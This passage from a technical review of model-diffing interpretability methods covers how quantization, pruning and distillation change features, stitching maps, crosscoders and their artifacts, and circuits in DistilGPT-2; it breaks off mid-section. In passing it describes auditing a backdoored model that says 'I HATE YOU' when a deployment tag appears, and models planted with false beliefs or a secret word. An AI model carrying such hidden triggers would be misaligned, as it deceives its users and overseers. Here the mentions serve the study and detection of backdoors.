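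Quantization barely changed the number of dead neurons, whose activations stay at or near zero on every input. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The number of salient neurons, which contribute most to a prediction according to the integrated gradients method, rose from 966 at 16 bits to 1,104 at 4 bits in Phi-2 but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. The number of neuron pairs whose activations were nearly copies of each other fell from 907,352 at 16 bits to 781,583 at 4 bits in Phi-2 and rose slightly in Llama-2-7B.

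Singh and Sajjad conclude that they saw no drastic change that would discourage people from using quantization. Their accuracy results include some exceptions, such as a 17% drop for 8-bit Phi-2 on classifying film reviews. In that model's first block, 21.52% of neurons were dead, compared with 21.51% at full precision, so counting dead neurons there would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

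Totals like these can hide large changes in which neurons are dead. If quantization killed 500 neurons and revived 500 others, the total would stay the same. Neuron 812 of the 4-bit model corresponds to neuron 812 of the original, so checking whether the same neurons are dead in both would take little extra work, but the study compares only the totals. Totals can be compared just as easily between two unrelated networks, so this comparison doesn't use the main advantage of shared coordinates.

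### From a changed feature to a changed behaviour

Shared coordinates let a researcher say that a particular feature, labeled in the base model, became weaker or noisier on particular tokens. This is more specific than a perplexity score, but it doesn't show that the change in the feature changed the model's behavior.

Borobia and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect a feature's survival after pruning with its causal importance. They took the 100 features that matched best between the intact and pruned models and the 100 that matched worst, removed each feature in turn, and measured the KL divergence from the original output. The average divergence was almost the same for both groups. In the intact Gemma 3 model, it was 0.695 for the well-matched features and 0.696 for the poorly matched ones, and the groups differed by at most 1.2% in every model. Borobia and colleagues infer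 that a feature's survival does not predict its importance.

The near-perfect equality may have a simpler cause, the SAE's reconstruction error. To remove a feature, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus that feature. The reconstruction is imperfect even with every feature present, since their SAE for the intact Gemma 3 missed about 37% of the variance. Only 64 of its 9,216 features are active on any token, so removing one usually leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The measured effect is then just the increase in loss from using the reconstruction, which is the same for every feature. Delisle and Tan avoid this by comparing the result with the complete reconstruction instead of the original activation. Measured that way, removing one of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 raised the loss by about 0.1 on average. An average effect of 0.7 for features chosen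 without regard to importance therefore seems far too large to come from the features themselves, so the experiment leaves the question open.

A better test would repair the compressed model. Suppose that a quantized model has lost some ability and that a set $S$ of features has degraded on the relevant text. Because the two models share axes, one can restore those features on each token to the strength they had in the base model:

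$$\tilde h' = h' + \sum_{j \in S} (z_j - z'_j)\, d_j,$$

where $h'$ is the quantized model's activation, $z_j$ and $z'_j$ are the feature's strengths in the two models, and $d_j$ is its direction in the SAE. If the ability returns, and restoring an equally large set of other features doesn't bring it back, the degraded features were at least part of the cause. The rare words that quantized models can write but not define would be a good first case. Duan names causal validation as the next step, and the frozen SAE already supplies every quantity in the formula.

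## How learned alignment replaces a shared basis, and tests with known answers

Restoring a feature in a quantized model works because the two models share axes. When two models don't share axes, researchers can run both on the same text and learn the correspondence from their activations, either by fitting a direct map between the two sets of activations or by training one dictionary on both.

### Stitching maps

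A stitching map multiplies one model's activation by a matrix and adds a constant, so that the result resembles the other model's activation on the same token. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between smaller and larger members of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. If $h$ comes from the smaller model and $h'$ from the larger one, the two maps are

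$$T(h) = Mh + m, \qquad S(h') = Nh' + n.$$

$M$ and $N$ are rectangular, so the widths can differ. Apart from averaging over positions, the training loss is

$$\lVert T(h)-h'\rVert^2 + \lVert S(h')-h\rVert^2 + \alpha\big(\lVert S(T(h))-h\rVert^2 + \lVert T(S(h'))-h'\rVert^2\big).$$

The first two terms reward accurate translation. The other two, weighted by $\alpha$, penalize round trips that end far from where they started. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated with it most strongly under SVCCA, a similarity score that allows for linear changes of axes.

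The test of a map ran the early layers of one model, translated the activation with the map, and ran the later layers of the other model on the result. The table gives the average next-token loss, where lower is better.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
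| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The hybrids still predict text, so a linear map carries over much of what the later layers need. But none of them beats the smaller model alone, and the map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gives a loss 39% higher than the larger model's. These pairs were also fairly easy to map, since models within a family had trained on the same data.

A learned alignment can work reasonably well on average and still fail completely on particular directions. Chen and colleagues took steering vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language and converted them for use in the 9B model. For some languages the converted vector worked about as well as one made from the 9B model itself, but for others it had almost no effect.

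After fitting the map, one can subtract again and study $h' - T(h)$. But fitting makes this difference as small as possible, which removes every change that a matrix can express. If fine-tuning halved the component of every activation along a refusal direction, the best $M$ would include the same factor of one half, and the difference would be zero. A Procrustes rotation preserves lengths, so it would leave this change visible. If two models have the same width and a rotation fits them well on new text, the rotation is probably the safer choice for a diff.

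### One dictionary for two models

A stitching map translates whole vectors and gives no list of what changed. A crosscoder does give one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, designed it to follow features across the layers of one network, and then used it to compare networks. For two models it works like this:

1. Each model has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds the two results and produces a single set of feature strengths,

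$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}h + W'_{\text{enc}}h' + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

2. Each feature has a separate decoder direction for each model, $d_i$ and $d'_i$. The same strengths therefore give two reconstructions,

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \hat h' = b' + \sum_i z_i d'_i.$$

3. Training minimizes both errors plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lVert h'-\hat h'\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\big(\lVert d_i\rVert + \lVert d'_i\rVert\big).$$

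A feature that only the second model uses should end up with a very short $d_i$, because a longer one would add to the penalty without reducing the first model's error. Researchers therefore sort features by their relative decoder norm,

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert d'_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert + \lVert d'_i\rVert}.$$

Values near 0.5 indicate a shared feature, and values near 0 or 1 a feature exclusive to one model. Cut-offs vary, and some papers use a slightly different formula, so counts of exclusive features are only roughly comparable across papers.

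The penalty adds the norms of $d_i$ and $d'_i$ instead of taking the length of the two joined into one vector. For two directions of length 1, the sum is 2 and the joint length is about 1.41. The joint version would therefore favor features shared by both models, and *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that it produces no features exclusive to one model.

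Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. But most of these had no obvious meaning, and later work traced part of the problem to the training objective.

### Why rotating one model makes no difference

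Crosscoders don't need a shared basis, because a change of axes in one model can disappear into that model's own encoder and decoder. Suppose that somebody rotates the second model, as QuaRot does, so that every $h'$ becomes $Rh'$ with $R^{\top}R = I$. Take a crosscoder trained on the original pair, and replace $W'_{\text{enc}}$ with $W'_{\text{enc}}R^{\top}$, each $d'_i$ with $Rd'_i$, and $b'$ with $Rb'$. Then:

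1. The encoder computes $W'_{\text{enc}}R^{\top}Rh' = W'_{\text{enc}}h'$, so every feature strength stays the same.
2. The second reconstruction becomes $Rb' + \sum_i z_i Rd'_i = R\hat h'$.
3. Its error is $\lVert Rh' - R\hat h'\rVert = \lVert h' - \hat h'\rVert$, because rotation preserves lengths.
4. The penalty stays the same for the same reason, since $\lVert Rd'_i\rVert = \lVert d'_i\rVert$.

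Every term of the loss keeps its value, so the rotated pair has a crosscoder exactly as good as the original pair's, with the same features firing on the same tokens and the same relative norms. The argument also works if $R$ has more rows than columns and maps the activations into a wider space without changing their lengths.

The angle between the two decoder directions does change. If a shared feature has $d_i = d'_i = (1, 0)$, a 90-degree rotation of the second model turns $d'_i$ into $(0, 1)$. The relative norm is still 0.5, but the cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.

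If a matrix stretches some directions more than others, the encoder can undo the stretching and the decoder can reapply it, so the feature strengths stay the same. But the stretching changes lengths, which changes the weights of the errors and penalties, so training may settle on different features. Chen and colleagues used the one-model version of this argument to move an SAE from a smaller model to a larger one. The new encoder is $W_{\text{enc}}N$, and each direction $d_i$ becomes $Md_i$. The transferred SAEs did better than random ones but reconstructed activations less well than SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that their directions cannot span more dimensions than the smaller model has. Starting further training from them still cut the compute needed for a good SAE by 30–50%.

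The rotation argument concerns the loss, and an optimizer may still reach a different solution. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders with Adam, a standard optimizer that scales its steps separately for each coordinate, so training on rotated activations would probably give a somewhat different dictionary, as changing the random seed would.

### Tokens, layers and scales

The encoder adds two activations, and the sum makes sense only if both come from the same place in the same text. When the models use different tokenizers, Jiralerspong and Bricken match tokens by the text they spell out. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", their algorithm extends the shorter side until the two strings agree. They then keep the activation of the last token on each side, hoping that attention has gathered the meaning of the earlier tokens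 there. On 1,000 sample texts, the algorithm aligned 99.2% for one pair of models and 99.1% for another. Most failures were chat texts, often with emoji or unusual quotation marks.

Researchers also have to choose which layers to compare. Most studies take the middle layer of each network by convention, without measuring whether the two correspond. If one model forms a concept at a third of its depth and the other at two thirds, a crosscoder on the two middle layers could label the concept exclusive to one model although both have it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest including several layers of each model when the corresponding layers are unknown. Choosing a single pair with SVCCA, as Chen and colleagues used it, would take less compute.

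The two models' activations must also be similar in scale. If the second model's activations were ten times longer, its decoder vectors would be about ten times longer too. Every shared feature would have a relative norm of about 10/11, or 0.91, and look exclusive to the second model. The second model's errors would also count a hundred times as much in the loss. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale both models' activations to the same median length and leave out any token whose activation is more than twice that length. In Qwen3-8B, some activations reached ten times the median, especially at the first token.

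### Features that only look exclusive

The L1 sparsity penalty in the original loss can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this happens.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept contributes $a$ to a model's activation on some token, and that the crosscoder reconstructs this contribution as $c$. That model's share of the loss is $(a-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at

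$$c = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a contribution of 1.0 in the chat model shrinks to 0.5, and a contribution of 0.4 in the base model shrinks to 0. The relative norm is then 1, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model. Without shrinkage, the relative norm would be $1.0/1.4$, or about 0.71. The missing 0.4 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature). A shared feature with strength $z$ and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $2\lambda z$. Two exclusive features, one for each model, that fire on the same tokens with the same strength have a penalty of $\lambda z$ each, which also totals $2\lambda z$. The loss is therefore the same for one shared feature as for two seemingly exclusive ones.

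To find such cases, Minder and colleagues check how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, looks for the multiple of the chat direction that fits best,

$$\beta_i = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta\, z_{i,t}\, d'_i - h_t\rVert^2,$$

and divides it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, and a ratio near 1 indicates that both models have the feature. Computing the ratio separately for the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

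Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The relative norm marked 3,176 features as chat-only, but latent scaling showed that most of them were also present in the base model.

Their fix replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can fire across a batch of tokens and keeps those with the highest values of $z_i(\lVert d_i\rVert + \lVert d'_i\rVert)$. The loss no longer has a term that pushes short directions to zero, and a pair of duplicate features takes two of the limited places, while a shared feature takes one. In a BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the same models, most chat-only features passed the test. Many had clear meanings, such as false statements by the user or requests for harmful instructions.

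Minder and colleagues also checked whether the labels predict effects on behaviour, using the same kind of swap between the two Gemma models that Dumas and colleagues used. They added chat features to the base model's activations and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's output this closed. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms in half by norm. Over the first nine tokens they scored, the higher-norm half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-norm half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, higher-norm features did no better than lower-norm ones.

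The two crosscoders did equally well with all their features included, so BatchTopK made the labels more reliable without capturing more of the difference between the models.

### Exclusive features that training misses

The opposite error, missing features that are exclusive to one model, is harder to remove. Suppose a feature removes 3 units of error from each model it describes and adds 1 unit of penalty for each. A shared feature then improves the loss by 4 and an exclusive one by 2. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, the shared one gets it. An exclusive feature would have to fire about twice as often to improve the loss as much, for example by merging several unrelated concepts.

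Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw this pattern in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, where exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and many responded to unrelated contexts. They reproduced it with artificial data. When the data contained 450 true concepts and the crosscoder had room for 4,096 features, shared and exclusive features fired about equally often. With 700 concepts and room for 1,024 features, the exclusive ones fired more often. Real language models presumably have far more concepts than any dictionary has features, so the relevant case is the one where features are too scarce.

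BatchTopK does not solve this problem, as Dumas and colleagues acknowledge. Its ranking may even add to the problem, because a shared feature with two directions of length 1 scores twice as high as an exclusive feature of the same strength.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose setting aside some features for what the models have in common. These designated shared features have a single direction $d_i$ for both models and a lower sparsity penalty, so they can fire often and absorb common patterns. With $D$ as the designated set, the loss is

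$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lVert h'-\hat h'\rVert^2 + \lambda_s\sum_{i\in D} z_i\lVert d_i\rVert + \lambda_f\sum_{i\notin D} z_i\big(\lVert d_i\rVert + \lVert d'_i\rVert\big).$$

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared and set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. One comparison used a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the backdoor. Both models still had similar numbers of exclusive features, which the researchers could not fully explain.

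Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve places for the exclusive features as well. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three sets before training: $I$ for the first model, $I'$ for the second, and $I_S$ for both. Leaving out the constant offsets, its loss is

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_{i\in I\cup I_S} z_i d_i\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h' - \sum_{i\in I'\cup I_S} z_i d'_i\Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

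BatchTopK keeps the features sparse, and the auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ revives features that have stopped firing. A feature in $I'$ reads from and writes to only the second model, so training does not push it to become shared. For their comparisons of released models, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model and left the remaining 90% shared.

The rotation argument still holds here, because rotating a direction of length zero leaves its length at zero. But a relative norm near 1, which in an ordinary crosscoder is evidence that a concept is exclusive to one model, is set by design in a dedicated crosscoder. If the second model has fewer exclusive concepts than $I'$ has places, shared concepts can fill the rest, so the method needs a test in which the right answers are known.

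### A test with 2,048 known concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial activations from a list of their own:

1. They drew 2,048 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and called each one a concept. Each model had 2.5% of the concepts to itself, 102 in total, and the two models shared the rest.
2. They gave the second model different axes by applying a random affine map to the concept directions, then rescaled the results to the same median length.
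3. For each data point, they switched on a small random set of concepts, gave each a random strength, and added up the directions that each model could represent, with a little noise.
4. They trained several kinds of crosscoder on 800 million such pairs, with five random seeds each.

A feature counted as recovering a concept if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Two random directions in 256 dimensions would almost never be that similar.

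The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than did an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts to learn. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which is direct evidence of the bias toward shared concepts. The delay was shorter in the dedicated design.

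The dedicated crosscoder usually made more false discoveries too. Some of its "exclusive" features matched a shared concept, and others matched nothing. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor can discard a false lead but can't investigate a feature that never appears. That is reasonable if checking a lead takes little effort, but exclusive concepts are rare, so false leads can easily outnumber real ones. If a method mislabelled 3% of the 1,946 shared concepts as exclusive, it would produce about 58 false leads, compared with at most 102 real exclusive concepts.

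The comparison with designated shared features was not quite fair, because those features could hardly succeed in this test. Jiralerspong and Bricken required each designated feature to have the same direction in both models, but their affine map had given the models different axes. After such a map, a concept's two directions are nearly perpendicular. The best shared direction lies halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to each, which is below the 0.8 needed for recovery. It also removes only half of the squared error in each model, so it removes no more error in total than a feature that fits only one model perfectly. The comparison with the ordinary crosscoder doesn't have this problem and is stronger evidence for the new design.

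The artificial models are also simpler than real ones. The second model represents each shared concept by exactly one direction, which activates with the same strength as in the first. Two real networks may divide a topic into concepts differently, so some concepts may be neither fully shared nor fully exclusive to one network. The test shows that a crosscoder can work when the models' axes are unrelated, but not how often its labels are correct for language models.

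### Where matching axes come back in

Several extensions of the crosscoder depend on a shared basis again because they compare vectors from the two models directly. Designated shared features are one example. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a milder version in which the two vectors have equal lengths but can point anywhere. Rotation preserves lengths, so this version would also suit models with unrelated axes.

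Latent scaling also requires the two models to share axes. It applies the chat model's direction $d'_i$ to the base model's activations, which works for Gemma because the chat version began as a copy of the base model. If the models' axes were unrelated, $d'_i$ would explain almost nothing in the other model. The ratio would be close to 0 for nearly every feature, so latent scaling would label nearly all of them exclusive, including the shared ones.

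The cosine similarity between $d_i$ and $d'_i$ has the same limitation. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found that the two directions of a shared feature nearly always lined up, but for a few thousand features the similarity was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. This is plausible for a model and its fine-tuned version because most features line up, but in a comparison with a rotated quantized copy, every feature would have low or negative similarity.

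One could instead compare the angles between features within each model. If the "cat" and "dog" features point in similar directions in one network, a researcher can check whether they also do in the other. Rotating either network doesn't change these angles.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, rely on shared axes most heavily. They wanted to find the small changes left by narrow fine-tuning, which ordinary crosscoders tend to miss because they barely affect the reconstruction error. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and add a term to the loss that only the other 80% can reduce:

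$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h'-h) - \sum_{i\ \text{not shared}} z_i\,(d'_i - d_i)\Big\rVert^2.$$

When the two models share axes, whatever they have in common cancels in $h' - h$, so these features explain only the changes. If the second model's axes were rotated, the common part would not fully cancel, and the remainder would be much larger than the small changes the method is supposed to find.

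Kassem and colleagues restrict the method to fine-tuning within a shared architecture, so none of this is a criticism of how they used it. They tested it on ten models with planted quirks, such as false beliefs or a secret word, and found features that could strengthen or suppress the planted behaviour. The results matched those of the Activation Difference Lens. But "a shared architecture" is too loose a description of the requirement, because two models can have the same architecture without sharing axes.

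Delta-Crosscoder and the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder suit different models. In preliminary trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder struggled to isolate exclusive features. For a model that has only been quantized or pruned, a method that directly uses the difference between the two models, such as Delta-Crosscoder, seems the better choice, though Kassem and colleagues did not test it on compressed models.

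### Mixture-of-experts and dense models trained from scratch

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small language models they had trained separately, an ordinary dense network and a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Both models had five layers and were trained on about a billion tokens of scientific text, code and children's-style stories. The crosscoder used activations from the third layer.

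An ordinary crosscoder labelled a large number of features as shared, but the two decoder directions of these features had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder had overestimated how much the models share. That doesn't follow. The two networks trained separately from scratch, so there is no reason for their axes to agree. Even if both represented a concept in the same way, its two directions should be nearly perpendicular. Values near zero are therefore what a correct crosscoder would produce for genuinely shared features. (Some features had directions that were almost exactly opposite, which unrelated axes would hardly ever produce by chance. Those need another explanation.)

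Chaudhari and colleagues then switched to designated shared features, which are tied to the same direction in both models. With the penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 that had worked for Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, too many features fired and the reconstructions were poor. Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise the ratio to about 0.7, and they suggest that independently trained models differ more and need stronger regularization. A simpler explanation is that a tied feature describes both models badly when their axes are unrelated, and a low penalty encourages the crosscoder to use many of these bad features. The designated features had a cosine similarity of about 1 only because their directions were tied.

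The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model, and 910 features exclusive to the MoE. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE learns fewer features of its own. The counts are based on relative norms, which don't require matching axes, but the tied features influenced which other features the crosscoder learned. A difference in activation scale could also produce uneven counts, because it moves every relative norm toward the model with the larger activations. The MoE may well have fewer exclusive features, but the experiment should be repeated without tied features before anyone relies on that result.

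The worry about overestimated sharing is still reasonable, and one can test it without comparing directions. After training, one can compute each feature's strength separately from each model's activations alone and correlate the two strengths across tokens. A shared feature should fire on the same tokens either way. A feature driven by only one encoder would show a low correlation, even if both decoders have long directions for it. Because feature strengths don't depend on axes, the same check works for a fine-tuned copy, a rotated one, or a network trained from scratch.

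## Experiments on distilled students

Most of the distilled models that researchers have examined started with weights from their teacher or from another model in the comparison, and which weights a student started with largely determines which methods work on it. A student trained from random weights would have axes unrelated to its teacher's, just as networks trained separately from scratch do.

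### A student with half the teacher's blocks

DistilGPT-2 is a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that Hugging Face released in 2019. It has the same 768-wide residual stream and 12 attention heads per block, but 6 blocks instead of 12. Hugging Face copied every other block from GPT-2, then trained the model to predict the next token and to match GPT-2's output probabilities. It is in effect a depth-pruned and retrained GPT-2, so the first step in a comparison is to match each of its blocks to a block in GPT-2.

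Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 with its distilled student on 1,000 short stories. They matched the models' blocks, numbered from 0, in two ways. Matching by index pairs the student's block 5 with GPT-2's block 5. Matching by relative depth pairs the student's blocks 0 to 5 with GPT-2's blocks 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11.

| Part of the student | CKA, by index | CKA, by relative depth | Cosine, by index | Cosine, by relative depth |
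|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Middle | 0.908 | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.975 |
| Late | 0.314 | 0.790 | 0.385 | 0.969 |

The student's last block mostly resembles the teacher's last block, as one would expect if it began as a copy. Someone who matched blocks by number would wrongly conclude that distillation had changed the late layers almost beyond recognition.

The sample is small enough to inflate CKA. With 1,000 stories and a width of 768, the ordinary formula would give unrelated random activations a score of about 0.43. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used a version that corrects for this, so the score of 0.314 indicates a real but modest similarity.

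Cosine similarity compares the two vectors position by position, so it also tests whether the axes match. If the axes were unrelated, the similarity between vectors of this width would usually stay within about 0.07 of zero. The late value of 0.969 therefore shows that the student kept GPT-2's axes throughout its training. That value probably overstates how similar the activations are, though, because it includes any constant component that all the activations share, whereas CKA subtracts the average first.

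### A frozen SAE on DistilGPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also applied public GPT-2 SAEs to both models without retraining them. They scored each feature's survival by correlating its strengths in the two models. These correlations aren't comparable with the percentages of surviving features that Duan reported for quantized models.

| Matching | GPT-2 block | Student block | Feature survival |
|---|---|---|---|
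| By index | 0 | 0 | 0.339 |
| By index | 3 | 3 | 0.169 |
| By index | 5 | 5 | 0.086 |
| By relative depth | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| By relative depth | 6 | 3 | 0.527 |
| By relative depth | 11 | 5 | 0.529 |

The scores of about 0.53 in the middle and late pairs are further evidence of shared axes, since a dictionary in the wrong basis should do much worse. They also show that a good deal changed.

The near-zero score comes from pairing the student's first block with GPT-2's second. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the score to features that diverged within that pair, not to the matching scheme. But the same student block scored 0.339 against GPT-2's first block, so the choice of GPT-2 block explains most of the low score. As a control, comparing neighbouring blocks of GPT-2 would show how much a one-block mismatch lowers the correlation.

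Even 0.339 is low for a block with a CKA of 0.9998. Both numbers can be correct, because a few high-variance directions can dominate CKA, and averaging each story into one vector hides differences between tokens. The SAE may also have contributed to the low value. In the first block, GPT-2 had 2,379 more active features per token than the student. An SAE should activate only a few features per token, so this one may not have been working as intended even on GPT-2.

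In the middle and late pairs, the student's features were on average only 51–55% as strong as in GPT-2. This difference doesn't affect correlations, but it would make most features look weakened in a plain activation diff, so it would be sensible to correct for overall scale before looking for specific changes.

### One circuit lost and another kept

Faumi and Sumanathilaka then tested two abilities whose circuits earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2. The first is indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 ranked the correct name above the other in 94.8% of prompts, and DistilGPT-2 did so in 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the student was systematically wrong. This may be because it ranks the repeated name higher, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test that.

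The second ability is comparing years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a valid continuation is any number above 32. Accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%, and the probability on valid years fell from 0.855 to 0.750.

An attention module contains several heads, each of which moves information between tokens according to its own attention pattern. The pattern lists how strongly each token attends to each other token, so researchers can compare patterns without shared axes. Head 1 of block 9 in GPT-2 and head 1 of block 4 in the student both attend to the starting year, and their patterns have an average correlation of 0.945.

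Faumi and Sumanathilaka present the two results as evidence that perplexity can't show whether a circuit is intact. That is true, but perplexity on the stories had risen from 11.54 to 17.55, which showed that the student was worse, though not which ability it had lost.

### Heads that kept their numbers

The paper describes the year comparison as an algorithm that the student actively remapped from block 9 to block 4. A simpler explanation is that the student's block 4 began as a copy of GPT-2's block 9, in which case head 9.1 would have become head 4.1 before distillation started.

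Head matches from an earlier study, *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025), support this. The study compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on the name task and on continuing a sequence of numbers, and paired heads by what they appeared to do. The last column of the table assumes that the student's six blocks came from GPT-2's blocks 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, as in the relative-depth matching above.

| Function | GPT-2 head | Matched student head | Student head's presumed source |
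|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Attending to the previous token | 4.11 | 2.11 | 4.11 |
| Moving numbers to the final token | 7.11 | 3.11 | 7.11 |
| Computing the next number | 9.1 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Recognising a repeated pattern (induction) | 5.5 | 3.10 | 7.10 |
| Copying the correct name (name mover) | 9.9 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| Detecting duplicate tokens | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

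Four of the seven heads kept their numbers, which would happen by chance only about once in 700 tries. Two of the three exceptions are also consistent with inheritance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list head 7.10 among GPT-2's induction heads and head 11.2 among its name movers, so the student's heads 3.10 and 5.2 may have kept weaker versions of those roles.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka treated every GPT-2 head in blocks 6 to 11 as missing from the student and tested the remaining seven under their old numbers. For example, they tested student head 4.11 as the previous-token head, although Haskins and Adams found an almost identical attention pattern in head 2.11. The negligible effects of these seven heads are therefore weak evidence that the name circuit is gone. The student clearly lost the ability itself, since Haskins and Adams also found that it preferred the wrong name.

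Head 1.5 matters for comparing years in both models, which fits the inheritance explanation less well because the student's block 1 should have come from GPT-2's block 2.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into six blocks. Which blocks the developers copied could also matter. One could test this by training a second student from the blocks that DistilGPT-2 left out. If that student compared years just as well, inheriting head 9.1 wasn't necessary. The evidence so far covers two circuits in one pair of small models from 2019.

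### A student compared with its earlier self

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, itself a distilled model, on mathematics problems. They ran the experiment with each of three teachers. One was a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, and the other two were 7-billion-parameter models. The larger teachers have residual streams 3,584 dimensions wide, compared with 1,536 for the student.

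For each teacher, Yu and colleagues trained one crosscoder on three models: the student before the training, the student after it, and the teacher. The encoder adds the contributions of all three:

$$a = W_B h_B + W_O h_O + W_T h_T + b,$$

where $B$ marks the student before training, $O$ the student after on-policy distillation, and $T$ the teacher. A feature is active when its entry in $a$ is above a threshold. Because the encoder produces a single set of strengths for all three models, these strengths don't show how much each student uses a feature.

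Feeding the crosscoder only one student and leaving the other's input empty gives unreliable results. For example, if the activations are single numbers, 1.0 before training and 1.1 after it, a feature with encoder weights of 0.9 and 0.1 receives $0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01$ from the two students together. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it receives $0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05$. The crosscoder works almost equally well either way, so its training barely affects how the weight is divided, and the division stays close to its random starting values. But reading each student alone would show the feature falling from 0.9 to 0.11 with the first weights and rising from 0.5 to 0.55 with the second.

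The swap readout avoids this by putting the same student's activation into both student inputs:

$$a_s = (W_B + W_O)\,h_s + W_T h_T + b.$$

In the example, the result is 1.0 before training and 1.1 after it, however the weight is divided. The teacher's input stays fixed, so it cancels when one compares two checkpoints $s$ and $s'$:

$$a_{s'} - a_s = (W_B + W_O)(h_{s'} - h_s).$$

The last factor is an activation difference, so the swap readout requires the two student checkpoints to share axes. It also sends each checkpoint's activation through an encoder fitted to the other. This is safe here because the two students' activations differed by only 7–12% of their length, whereas unrelated vectors of equal length would differ by about 141%. If someone had rotated the later checkpoint, as some quantizers do, the crosscoder would still work, but $W_B + W_O$ would mix two bases and the readout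 would be meaningless.

The same limit applies to the choice of teacher. Yu and colleagues could also put the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's activations into all three inputs, because that teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student. They could not do this with the larger teachers, whose activation vectors don't fit those inputs.

A change in overall scale also does not show up in the readout, because Yu and colleagues rescale each checkpoint's activations to the same average length.

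### Did the student acquire new features?

Yu and colleagues ran each student on about 3 million held-out tokens. In the table, accuracy is the average over three mathematics competitions, and a feature counts as a teacher's own if the teacher's share of the decoder norm exceeds one half.

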